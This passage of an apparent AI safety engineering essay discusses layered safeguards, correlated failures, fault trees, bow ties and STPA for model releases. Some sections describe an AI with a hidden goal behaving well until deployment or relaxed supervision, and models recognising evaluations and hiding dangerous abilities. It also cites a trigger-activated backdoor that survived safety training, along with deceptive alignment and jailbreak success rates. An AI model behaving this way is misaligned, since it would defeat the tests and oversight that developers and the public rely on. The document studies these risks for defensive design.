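- AI watchdogs catch misbehaving systems nine times out of ten.

The multiplication works only for a danger that all three layers could stop. If a user asks an agent to sabotage a town's water supply, fine-tuning could lead the model to refuse, the conscience could rule out the plan, and a watchdog could notice the agent's actions. But if an agent with harmless instructions chooses a harmful plan, there is no harmful request to refuse, so only the other two layers apply, and they leave 0.01. The percentages are also shares of different things (requests, decisions and cases of misbehaviour), so combining them into one figure requires further assumptions.

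Hendrycks sees it as a strength that safeguards address different areas, because together they cover more hazards. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents, likewise describes layers that each address a different failure mode and partly cover one another's gaps. It warns that checks on an agent's actions cannot fully make up for information corrupted at an earlier stage. This variety is a good reason to have many layers, but it makes the simple multiplication less appropriate.

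Another of Hendrycks's examples fits the arithmetic better, because every layer addresses the same hazard, unexpected abilities in a new model. Developers could increase computing power threefold instead of tenfold between training runs, test each model for dangerous abilities, release it to a few users first, and monitor it afterwards. Even here, both the tests and the monitoring could miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

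Three layers leave 0.001 of the original risk if each removes 90% of the risk *still present*. But the 90% for fine-tuning refers to all the harmful requests the model receives. A later layer sees only the cases that earlier layers missed, and these may be unusually hard to catch. To multiply correctly, an analyst needs the share of those remaining cases that the next layer misses. A layer's miss rate across all harmful requests gives this share only if the layers fail independently.

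*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the miss rates of layers can be multiplied only if the layers are independent. It also complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### One shared cause

Suppose that each layer still fails 10% of the time, but a tenth of its failures come from one cause that defeats every layer. The shared cause then strikes 1% of the time, and each layer fails for its own separate reasons about 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is roughly

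0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107

This is over ten times the figure for independent layers, and the shared cause accounts for 93% of it.

| Number of layers | Remaining risk if independent | Remaining risk with the shared cause | Share of remaining cases that the newest layer misses, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 94% |

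The fourth layer would stop 90% of failures if tested alone, but it stops only 6% of those that get past the first three. Adding more layers of this kind cannot bring the risk below 0.01.

Halving the shared cause reduces the risk much more. If each layer's overall failure rate stays at 10%, the risk from three layers falls to about 0.0059. Another option is to add a fourth layer that the shared cause does not affect. If this layer failed half the time, but for reasons unrelated to the others, it would fail five times as often as each of them in a separate test, yet it would still cut the total risk to 0.0054. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research funding, arguing that a fairly unreliable method can deserve priority over a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances.

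The 10% share is only an illustration, but even a small overlap raises the risk. If 1% of each layer's failures had a common cause, the probability of all three layers failing would be about 0.002, twice the figure for independent layers.

### What AI safeguards have in common

Some developers use the same base model for an agent and its monitor. If a misleading document confuses the agent, it may confuse the monitor in the same way. In Vaid's experiments, though, the reviewer caught nearly every cheat by agents running on its own model. A shared model is more worrying when it cannot recognise the mistake.

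Safeguards inside a single model overlap even more. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) observes that some practitioners mistake a doughnut, one layer with one hole, for a stack of Swiss cheese. Instructions to follow a policy and training that makes compliance more likely can both shrink the hole. But both depend on the same model complying, so a developer should not count them as separate layers. Defence in depth requires other components around the model.

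Models from different companies also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

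*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a forecasting study, also found correlated errors across models. It compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Shared training data is one likely explanation. But a surprising outcome also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the correlation overstates how alike the models are. The cause of the correlation matters less for safeguards, because a case that is hard for every monitor can get past all of them.

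Similarity can also distort one model's judgement of another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked models to grade answers without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges still gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

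These studies measured wrong answers to ordinary questions, so they don't show how often two safety monitors would miss the same dangerous action. They do give developers a reason to measure that overlap. A team could collect the cases one monitor missed and count how many the next monitor also missed.

Organisations also create shared causes of failure. A fixed release date can shorten red teaming, leave monitors poorly adjusted and give staff too little time to investigate warnings. In Reason's terms, the deadline is a latent condition, and replacing one of the models would not remove it.

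*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. Two monitors have different sources of information if one reads a computer's activity logs and the other reads only the agent's account of its work. Separate authority means, for example, that the manager responsible for the release date cannot overrule the people who can stop the release.

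### Whether alignment methods fail together

Casper and colleagues (2023) raised the problem of shared failures early on, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They recommended combining safety measures with uncorrelated failure modes, but warned that these might be hard to find. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer.

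Dung and Mai examined the problem more systematically. They took seven alignment methods and asked whether each was vulnerable to seven general conditions, such as early deception by the model or a sudden jump in its abilities. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five:

- very high or suddenly increasing capability
- deception that emerges early in training
- narrow training that causes misbehaviour in unrelated areas
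- tasks that are about as hard to check as to perform
- safety training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

Two other inexpensive methods shared all five weaknesses. One replaces human ratings with ratings from an AI system, and the other uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Both were also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. On this analysis, adding both to RLHF would not protect a developer against any of the conditions that defeat RLHF.

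Debate and representation engineering were a more promising pair. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The two methods clearly shared only the last weakness on the list. Dung and Mai caution that nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, either alone or combined with representation engineering.

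They also cite experimental evidence that defences can fail together. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues studied a model with a behaviour that appeared only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training together failed to remove it. All three methods correct what a model does during training, so they can all miss a behaviour that stays hidden during training.

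The wider analysis consists of reasoned judgements, some of them inconsistent. Dung and Mai suggest in one place that iterated amplification, which builds stronger systems from human-guided teams of weaker ones, avoids the problem of early deception, and in another that it may not. They also count a method as vulnerable to a condition if it has any non-negligible chance of failing under it, so their ratings do not provide probabilities for the arithmetic above. They deliberately left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which work differently from training, so the failures of a company's full set of safeguards may overlap less than those of the seven methods.

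### A hazard that can search

Reason's model fits random faults best. Perneger (2005) points out in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that it draws attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action. Unlike a corroded valve, an intelligent adversary can wait for the alarm to break, make repeated attempts and learn from each one.

An attacker can become likely to get through layered defences just by trying many times. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would let through one attempt in 1,000, so an adversary who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. If those attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result.

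An adversary can do better than these figures suggest by learning from earlier attempts instead of trying at random. The average miss rate is then a poor measure of safety. A set of layers might stop 99.9% of ordinary harmful requests and still have one reliable path through, which an attacker can reuse after finding it.

Some AI systems might look for holes in the defences against them. Hendrycks concedes that a power-seeking AI would be adversarial in a way that most hazards are not. He also describes how a system with a hidden goal could behave well until people deployed it or relaxed their supervision. In the Swiss cheese model, such a system would be waiting to act until the holes lined up.

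Safety tests are especially prone to this problem. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. The 2026 report says AI models increasingly recognise some evaluations and behave differently in them. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, then red teaming, screening for dangerous abilities and the tests used to approve a release could all give false reassurance for the same reason.

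This objection applies to some AI accidents more than others. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder is not looking for gaps in the defences, so layers can catch its error much as they would catch a mechanical fault. Developers need to judge which kind of hazard they face before they rely on a failure rate measured in ordinary use.

### The case for imperfect layers

Defenders of layering reply that partial overlap reduces the benefit without removing it. In the shared-cause example, three layers cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.0107, still a ninefold improvement. If half of each layer's failures were shared, three layers would still halve the risk. Only complete overlap would make the extra layers worthless. For this reason, Dung and Mai prefer defence in depth to the search for one perfect method, despite their concern about shared failures. They doubt that any single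 method could be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The reply assumes that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. Hendrycks warns that extra defences make a system more complex and can interact in unexpected ways. He also notes that a careful operator may become less so when a machine seems to be handling part of the job. A company might likewise release a riskier model because it trusts its safeguards. A weak extra layer could then increase total risk.

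Safety researchers outside AI have had a similar argument about the model. Leveson regards it as an older chain-of-events model drawn in a new way, and Larouzee and Le Coze quote her objection that it assumes independent barriers. They answer that critics have concentrated on the simplified drawing from 2000 and ignored Reason's other versions. They think the model has helped industries examine the whole organisation and not just the person who made the last mistake. Reason said he never intended it as a scientific model that an experiment could refute.

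This defence works better for Reason's full account than for the AI diagrams, because the full account includes latent conditions, which explain how one decision can damage several barriers. People do not reliably learn such points from the drawing alone. When Perneger surveyed health professionals who were comfortable with the model, only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier as a way to do this.

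Layers can also help against an adversary who keeps searching for a way through, if the layers lead to the search being stopped. An adversary can keep trying when blocked attempts have no consequences, but if a blocked attempt alerts staff, they can suspend the user's account or halt the agent. With a 0.001 chance of success per attempt, stopping the adversary after ten attempts would hold the total chance to about 1%, compared with 63% after 1,000. This works only if the alarm reaches someone with the authority and time to act on it.

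## Bow-tie diagrams, fault trees and the limits of event chains

The Swiss cheese picture puts every safeguard in one row, whether it prevents an accident or limits the damage afterwards. A bow-tie diagram separates the two kinds, with an unwanted event in the middle and a triangle on each side. The left triangle contains the causes and the preventive barriers, which make the event less likely, and the right triangle contains the consequences and the protective barriers, which make it less severe.

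### How to draw a bow tie

The method takes little training. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study with developers of AI agents, the interviewer explained the diagram in a few sentences. Each developer then drew one for a risk they had tried to reduce:

1. Write the risk in the centre.
2. List its causes on the left, both technical and non-technical.
3. For each cause, add the controls that could stop it from leading to the event.
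4. List the possible consequences on the right.
5. Add controls that would reduce the harm or help people recover.

For a rock climber, the central event might be a fall. Chalk on the hands goes on the left because it improves grip, and a cushioned floor goes on the right. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks draws a bow tie whose central event is an AI system gaming its proxy goal in a harmful way. He puts limits on the system's power on the left and anomaly detection on the right, both familiar from the risk equation. Limits on power belong on both sides, because they reduce both the chance of gaming and the damage it does.

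### Choosing the central event

Moving the central event changes which barriers count as preventive. If the proxy-gaming diagram is centred on the harm to users instead of the start of the gaming, anomaly detection becomes preventive, because operators who catch the gaming early can prevent the harm. Hendrycks treats the Titanic's watertight compartments as preventive and its lifeboats as protective, which is right if the central event is the sinking. If it is the collision with the iceberg, the compartments are protective too. A company's count of preventive barriers therefore means little unless the company also states its central event.

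The choice of central event matters most when that event is irreversible. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) puts humans' loss of effective control over a powerful AI agent at the centre of its bow-tie diagram. The preventive barriers include red teaming, limits on computing power and interpretability tools. The protective barriers are an internationally coordinated shutdown, human oversight and a prepared incident response. All three protective barriers depend on people being able to stop or correct the agent, so they could work only if the loss of control were partial or temporary.

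An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing an earlier event, while recovery is still possible:

| Central event | Examples of preventive barriers | Examples of protective barriers |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions | Training, limited access | Automatic shutdown, incident response |
| People can no longer stop the agent | All of the above | Offline backups, critical systems that the agent cannot reach |
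| A permanent global catastrophe | All of the above | None |

In the last row, every useful measure has to be on the left. An empty right side means that the diagram starts too late to help plan a response.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA, which the 2022 course taught alongside the bow tie, works forward from the parts of a system. The method dates from a 1949 American military procedure, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a 2016 lecture. An analyst lists each component, the ways it could fail, the causes, and the effects on nearby parts and on the whole system. In a crane, defective bearings could stop the hoist motor, leaving the load hanging until someone repaired the motor. Touzet and colleagues apply the method to RLHF. They take deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals during training, as the failure mode, and suggest that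 it is caused by training that rewards answers for fooling human reviewers. FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it misses accidents that need a combination of failures. It also requires analysts to know the failure modes in advance. Kaestner and Vasilescu tell students always to list a wrong prediction as a failure mode of a machine learning component, but warn that students may not be able to break it down further.

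Analysts often rank the failures by multiplying scores for likelihood and severity, which can put them in the wrong order. The MIT lecture gives three events with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 3%, and severity ranks of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.12, so the third event seems least urgent. But these ranks show only which event is worse, not by how much. If the true severities were 0, 1 and 7, the products would be 0, 0.10 and 0.21, and the third event would be the most urgent.

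### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident and can handle combinations. Engineers at Bell Labs developed it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top, as the "top event", and asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. Gates connect the levels:

- An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough. In Hendrycks's example, a pump stops after either a mechanical or an electrical failure.
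- An AND gate means that all the causes must be present. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat.

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would cause the accident. A cut set with one event reveals a single point of failure. In Kaestner and Vasilescu's driverless train, an error in the vision system alone could trap a passenger in the doors. A second safeguard would add an AND gate, so that the vision system and the safeguard would both have to fail.

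A misplaced gate can change the meaning of a whole fault tree. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They join convincing fake media and a failure of human oversight with AND, then add targeted delivery and amplification by recommendation algorithms with OR. Without brackets, this would usually mean that amplification alone would destabilise the election, which they presumably did not intend.

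### An illustrative calculation

If analysts can estimate the probability of each basic event, they can calculate the probability of the accident. Take the accident to be a company releasing a model with a dangerous ability. The figures here are illustrative:

- The model has the ability: 0.1
- AND either of these happens:
  - the evaluation misses it: 0.02
  - OR the evaluation finds it but the company does not act: 0.01

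The company can ignore a finding only if the evaluation produces one, which happens 98% of the time when the ability is present. So the chance that the check fails is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

and the chance of a dangerous release is

0.1 × 0.0298 = 0.00298, or about 0.003

The tree also helps the company decide what to fix. A second, independent evaluation with the same miss rate would cut the chance of missing the ability from 0.02 to 0.0004. The total risk would fall to about 0.001, and 96% of that would come from findings the company ignored. A third evaluation would barely reduce the risk, so the company would do better to change who can stop a release.

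The estimate is accurate only if 0.02 is the miss rate for models that have the dangerous ability. If such models often recognised the test and hid the ability, the evaluation might miss half of them, and the risk would rise to about 0.05, about 17 times the first estimate. A miss rate measured on models that do not hide anything would not reflect this increase.

Analysts can also make a system look safer by dividing one barrier into several. The MIT lecture lists three aviation barriers, which keep aircraft more than 10, 5 and 1 nautical miles apart, each with a success rate of 99%. If the barriers were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But aircraft within 1 mile of each other are also within 5 and 10, so the true chance is one in a hundred. Even established industries can get failure estimates badly wrong. When Boeing certified the 787's batteries,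 it predicted no fires within 10 million flight hours, but two occurred within 52,000.

### Accidents without a failed component

Hendrycks classes bow ties, fault trees and the Swiss cheese model as event-chain models, which explain an accident as a sequence of events, each causing the next. He writes that safety engineers largely consider such models "overly simplistic and outdated", and raises three objections to them.

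Hendrycks first argues that accidents can happen when no component fails. His example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Sensors in the legs were supposed to detect the landing and turn off the engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered a landing, and the software shut down the engines too early. He concludes that each component did what its designers intended and that an unexpected interaction caused the crash.

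However, the designers did intend the software to ignore early signals, according to the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) by the Special Review Board of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which had managed the mission. The software was supposed to disregard anything the sensors reported before the lander was 40 metres above the surface. Instead, it stored the false signal and acted on it at that height. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. The board had no flight data to confirm this, but considered it the most probable cause.

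Whether a component failed therefore depends on how failure is defined, because the software ran as written but not as its designers intended. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to check that brief false signals would do no harm. Engineers also corrected some wiring without repeating the full test of the legs.

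The case is also weaker evidence against fault trees than it first appears, because engineers had used one to identify the dangerous interaction. After losing another Mars spacecraft that September, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to analyse the coming landing. Their fault tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, but the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing in a way that wrongly reassured them. The board later recommended more fault trees, covering the whole system from early in each project. Before launch, the engineers had made them only for certain mechanisms that had no backup.

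### Feedback loops and indirect causes

The second objection is that causes can form loops. Hendrycks describes a system that ranks advertisements by how often people click on them. People click more on whatever is at the top, so the system has to correct for position. If it corrects too little, an irrelevant advertisement can stay at the top because its position keeps attracting clicks. If it corrects too much, the top advertisement always appears to underperform, and the system keeps reordering the list.

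A fault tree could include "wrong estimate of the effect of position" as an event, but it would not show how today's ranking affects tomorrow's clicks, or whether the error would grow or correct itself. Fault trees deal poorly with delays and gradual changes because each event in them either happens or does not. Engineers would need a simulation or a live experiment to study this feedback loop.

The third objection is that indirect causes may matter more than the events themselves. If guests keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, the host could ask the clumsiest ones to be careful, but a larger room or a shorter guest list would work better. Crowding makes every spill more likely, even though no particular spill can be traced to it.

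In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson makes a similar criticism of Boeing's response to the 737 MAX crashes. The company's chief executive said that accidents always involve a chain of events, and that a software fix would break this one. Leveson asks whether competition with Airbus and weak regulation also contributed, though she acknowledges that she was speculating before the accident reports came out. A software fix would leave such pressures in place to cause a different accident.

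The loss of the Mars Polar Lander also had indirect causes. JPL had to deliver it for about half the cost of an earlier Mars lander, and the project usually accepted Lockheed Martin's answers to reviewers' concerns without independent technical advice. A tight budget is what Reason calls a latent condition, and it can weaken several safeguards at once. A fault tree would usually show the resulting failures on separate branches, without their common source.

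### Why courses still teach these methods

Engineers still use the older methods, so "outdated" is too strong a description. The MIT lecture calls fault tree analysis one of the most popular methods of hazard analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that nuclear engineers combine it with event trees, which trace an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes. Even Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes only that the assumptions behind the older tools are "no longer complete". Her proposed replacement, STAMP, still covers component failures but adds other causes. Courses can reasonably teach the older methods, provided that students also learn which accidents they miss.

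The older methods are also inexpensive and easy to explain. Slater and Hill describe bow ties as much simpler versions of combined fault and event trees, and credit the diagrams' lasting popularity to their value as prompts for discussion. A programmer, a lawyer and a manager can discuss the same diagram without learning any mathematics.

Fault trees can also be used to estimate probabilities, which is a major reason for their return in work on frontier AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describe using fault and event trees to map the routes to harm, then giving each step a probability. Touzet and colleagues argue that this lets regulators compare a model's estimated risk with a preset limit and helps developers find the steps where AI adds the most risk. They treat a score on a test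 of dangerous abilities as only one input to such an estimate.

Analysts often have to ask experts to estimate these probabilities because there is little historical data. Touzet and colleagues recommend using ranges instead of single figures and running thousands of simulations to see how the uncertainty affects the result. In the example above, a miss rate between 0.02 and 0.5 would give a risk between 0.003 and 0.05. Because that range is so wide, the company should study the miss rate before anything else.

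Simulations cannot make up for missing branches. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI, because many possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined. A total calculated from a fault tree covers only the routes the tree's makers thought of, so a regulator should treat it as a partial estimate. Fault trees are better suited to narrower questions, such as how a known dangerous ability could get past a company's checks.

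For broader questions, some researchers have chosen other methods. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gave low priority to fault trees, event trees, bow ties and FMEA on methodological grounds, citing a 2023 paper by Koessler and Schuett. It used STPA instead, which involves identifying who or what is supposed to control a system and then examining how that control could become unsafe.

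## STAMP and STPA: safety as a control problem

STPA applies STAMP, Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. She proposed the theory in the early 2000s, when engineers were finding that older methods missed hazards created by software. Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole system and not to any single part. An inspector can show that a car's brakes are reliable, but the safety of a road also depends on its drivers, junctions and speed limits. The *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains that parts that all work can still cause an accident by interacting unsafely.

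### Controllers and their process models

In STAMP, a controller is a person, team or program that directs something else, the controlled process. The controller gives commands, known as control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. Its job is to enforce safety constraints, such as "a train must not move while its doors are open". An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint.

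A controller chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the thing it controls. According to Thomas (2018), an MIT engineer who wrote the handbook with Leveson, this model covers the current state of the process and how that state can change. Feedback keeps the model up to date. When the model is wrong, a controller can give a command that would be right in other circumstances. Thomas (2024) teaches this with a spacecraft whose computer disables the thrusters in the air because its process model incorrectly indicates that the craft is on the ground. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in a similar way.

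People have process models too. The developers who accidentally trained GPT-2 to be offensive got no feedback while they slept, so they had no reason to doubt that the run was going well.

### From theory to method

STAMP is a set of assumptions about accidents and includes no procedure for analysing them. Engineers use STPA to look for hazards in advance and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to investigate accidents. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that investigators have applied CAST to the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2008 financial crisis. Both methods use the same diagram of who controls what, so a company that has already carried out STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly.

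Hendrycks's textbook covers STAMP briefly, as one of several systemic alternatives to event chains. Leveson's own book, *Engineering a Safer World*, is far more practical, with separate sections on defining losses, drawing a system's boundaries, describing control in social systems and allowing for controls that degrade over time. Developers need this detail because the idea that safety is a property of the whole system gives little guidance on where to begin.

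In a 2022 chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. One is to remove hazards from the whole system instead of focusing on each component's reliability. Another concerns the "curse of flexibility", Leveson's term for how designers add more complexity to software than they can manage safely because software is so easy to change. General-purpose AI models make this worse because a user can give one a new task in a single sentence, and no engineer will review the change.

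### The four steps applied to a model release

Suppose an AI company has a new model. Its evaluators test the model, its managers decide whether to release it, a monitoring team watches it in use, and a regulator oversees the company. The hazards in this example come from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, whose own main example was a coding agent inside a generic AI company.

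#### Step 1: define the purpose

Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. Here the loss is serious harm to the public. They then draw the system's boundary and list its hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A malicious user is outside the company's control and so is not a hazard in this sense, but a model that would help such a user is. The release has two main hazards:

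- The model is in use with safeguards too weak for its abilities.
- Essential services depend on the model and have no fallback.

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "safeguards must always match the model's abilities". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* adds constraints for when prevention fails. If the safeguards become too weak, the company must notice and either strengthen them or limit the model. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the model, repair the damage and keep the model out of use until the company has shown that the safeguards are adequate.

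#### Step 2: model the control structure

The analysts next draw a diagram of the controllers, their control actions and their feedback. It would contain the following information:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company | Sets rules, orders a delay or withdrawal | Safety reports, incident reports |
| Managers | The release | Approve, restrict or withdraw the model | Test results, monitoring reports |
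| Evaluators | The model during testing | Choose and run tests | The model's answers and actions |
| Monitoring team | The model in use | Blocks accounts, limits features | Usage records, complaints |

Drawing the control structure can reveal missing controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* did this for companies' published safety rules and the laws that apply to them, using a related method for early designs. Together, these documents identified an executive who could approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with matching power to pause or restrict a model and nobody responsible for reporting incidents to the regulator. Companies may have assigned these duties privately, but outsiders cannot check.

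#### Step 3: identify unsafe control actions

A control action is unsafe only in a particular context. Analysts consider four ways in which each action could lead to a hazard:

| Type | Approving the model | Withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Managers do not approve an update that fixes a dangerous flaw | Managers leave the model in use after finding serious misuse |
| Given when unsafe | Managers approve a model with weak safeguards | Managers withdraw a model that hospitals rely on, and the hospitals have no fallback |
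| Wrong timing or order | Managers approve the model before testing ends | Managers withdraw the model after harmful material has spread |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Approval stays in force after an update adds new abilities | Managers end the withdrawal before engineers fix the flaw |

The table treats delay and withdrawal as possible sources of harm too. A company that checked only for reckless approvals would miss the hospitals.

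#### Step 4: identify loss scenarios

Finally, analysts look for reasons why an unsafe action might occur, or why a safe one might not work. Thomas developed a scheme that covers each part of the control loop. Applied to the release, it leads to scenarios such as these:

- Managers get accurate test results but approve the model anyway, because a rival has just released a similar one.
- Managers approve the model because the evaluators tested an earlier version, which lacked the dangerous ability.
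- Managers restrict the model to vetted customers, but other customers' old access keys still work.
- Managers withdraw the model, but users have already built its faulty code into other software.

Each scenario suggests a requirement. For example, evaluators could record the exact version they tested, and engineers could make access keys expire whenever the policy changes. A fault tree of the same release might assign a single probability to managers ignoring a bad result. With STPA, analysts also ask why managers would ignore it, which helps them decide what to change.

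### Trials on AI products

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison of STPA with an older method, FMEA. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight experts who built or evaluated text-to-image models. They then applied both methods, unaltered, to several stages of development and use. Each analysis of a stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

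FMEA produced 22 failure modes for the preparation of training data, and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For the stage where developers combine the image model with filters in a product, FMEA produced 14 and STPA produced 16. These totals do not show which method is better, because the lists were incomplete and contained different kinds of items. The same person also led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other.

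STPA and FMEA both showed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA identified problems between teams, such as the possibility that the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them too late for the product team to use. The FMEA of the training data examined each filtering step in turn, and a late message between teams is not a fault in any of those steps.

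In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then tried STPA on three more varied systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to set insulin doses, and text-to-image tools for planning videos. They drew three control diagrams for each system. The sepsis case is a good example of an emergent hazard, because even if the warning model passed an accuracy test, a doctor who misunderstood its alerts could make the wrong diagnosis.

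The four steps worked for all three systems, but the researchers had to adapt them. They included losses that safety engineers would not usually consider, such as loss of privacy or creativity. They also found that an AI system's place in the diagram can change. If a hospital lets doctors ignore the sepsis alerts, the alerts are advice, but if it requires doctors to follow them, the system in effect controls the doctors. The researchers also adapted the method to account for abilities that change after release. Engineers have usually applied STPA to systems with fixed abilities, but retraining or new uses can take an AI system beyond what its safeguards were built for.

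These studies show that people can apply STPA to AI products in a reasonable time and find plausible problems. Nobody followed the products to see whether accidents became rarer, so the studies don't establish that the resulting changes prevent harm.

### Trials on frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario involving a frontier AI system. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Mylius found technical, human, organisational and operational causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. However, the sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using some systematic method than for choosing STPA.

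Mylius cites a pilot at Google as evidence of how much work an STPA takes. Two engineers spent five months working part-time on an STPA of the reliability of Google's services, a small effort for a large company. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot did not concern AI, and it is easier to judge in hindsight that an analysis would have prevented an incident than to prevent one.

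*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* covered a whole internal system in less depth. It defined six losses and eight hazards, then considered three controllers, which were a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent itself. The controllers' seven control actions could be unsafe in 22 ways. A language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios, which a separate copy of the model grouped into roughly 30 types. Many could occur without a broken component. For example, the safety team might see the danger but wait too long for permission to act, or each controller might assume that another was dealing with it. The analysis was based on public documents, so a company would have to check each scenario against its real controls.

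Companies may resist the method for other reasons. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Most of the interviews lasted about an hour, so they recorded first impressions of STPA rather than experience of using it. The interviewees liked that STPA was structured and started from harm to people. But they doubted that it would suit a model with no defined application, and one product manager said such methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Several wanted evidence that STPA worked before investing in it.

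The doubt about general-purpose models is partly justified. Analysts can't list every use of a language model, so an analysis of "the model in use" will be vague. They can do much more with a specific decision, such as a release, or a specific use, such as writing code inside the company. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon similarly limited their analysis of the image tools to the creation and publication of a particular output.

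### How developers identify hazards now

In 2025, Mylius reviewed the published safety frameworks of frontier AI companies. Some mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but none described a systematic way of finding hazards. Experts in a workshop may well identify the most serious dangers, but without a record of what they considered, nobody can tell which parts of the system they overlooked.

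Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found related weaknesses in safety cases for frontier AI. Most of these cases focus on a few catastrophic dangers, such as severe misalignment or help with making weapons, and it is unclear which hazards developers should include. One definition they discuss counts only disasters that cause billions of dollars in damage or kill thousands of people. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who should decide.

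STPA would partly clear up this confusion, because analysts state the losses before they look for hazards. A badly specified goal would then count as a hazard if it could contribute to any of those losses. But analysts still have to choose whose losses to include. The six losses in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* were all the company's own, including its reputation, revenue and control over its code. The analysts deliberately left losses such as deaths among the public to a separate analysis from society's point of view. A regulator that accepted a company's STPA without checking its list of losses could approve a thorough analysis that leaves out harm to the public.

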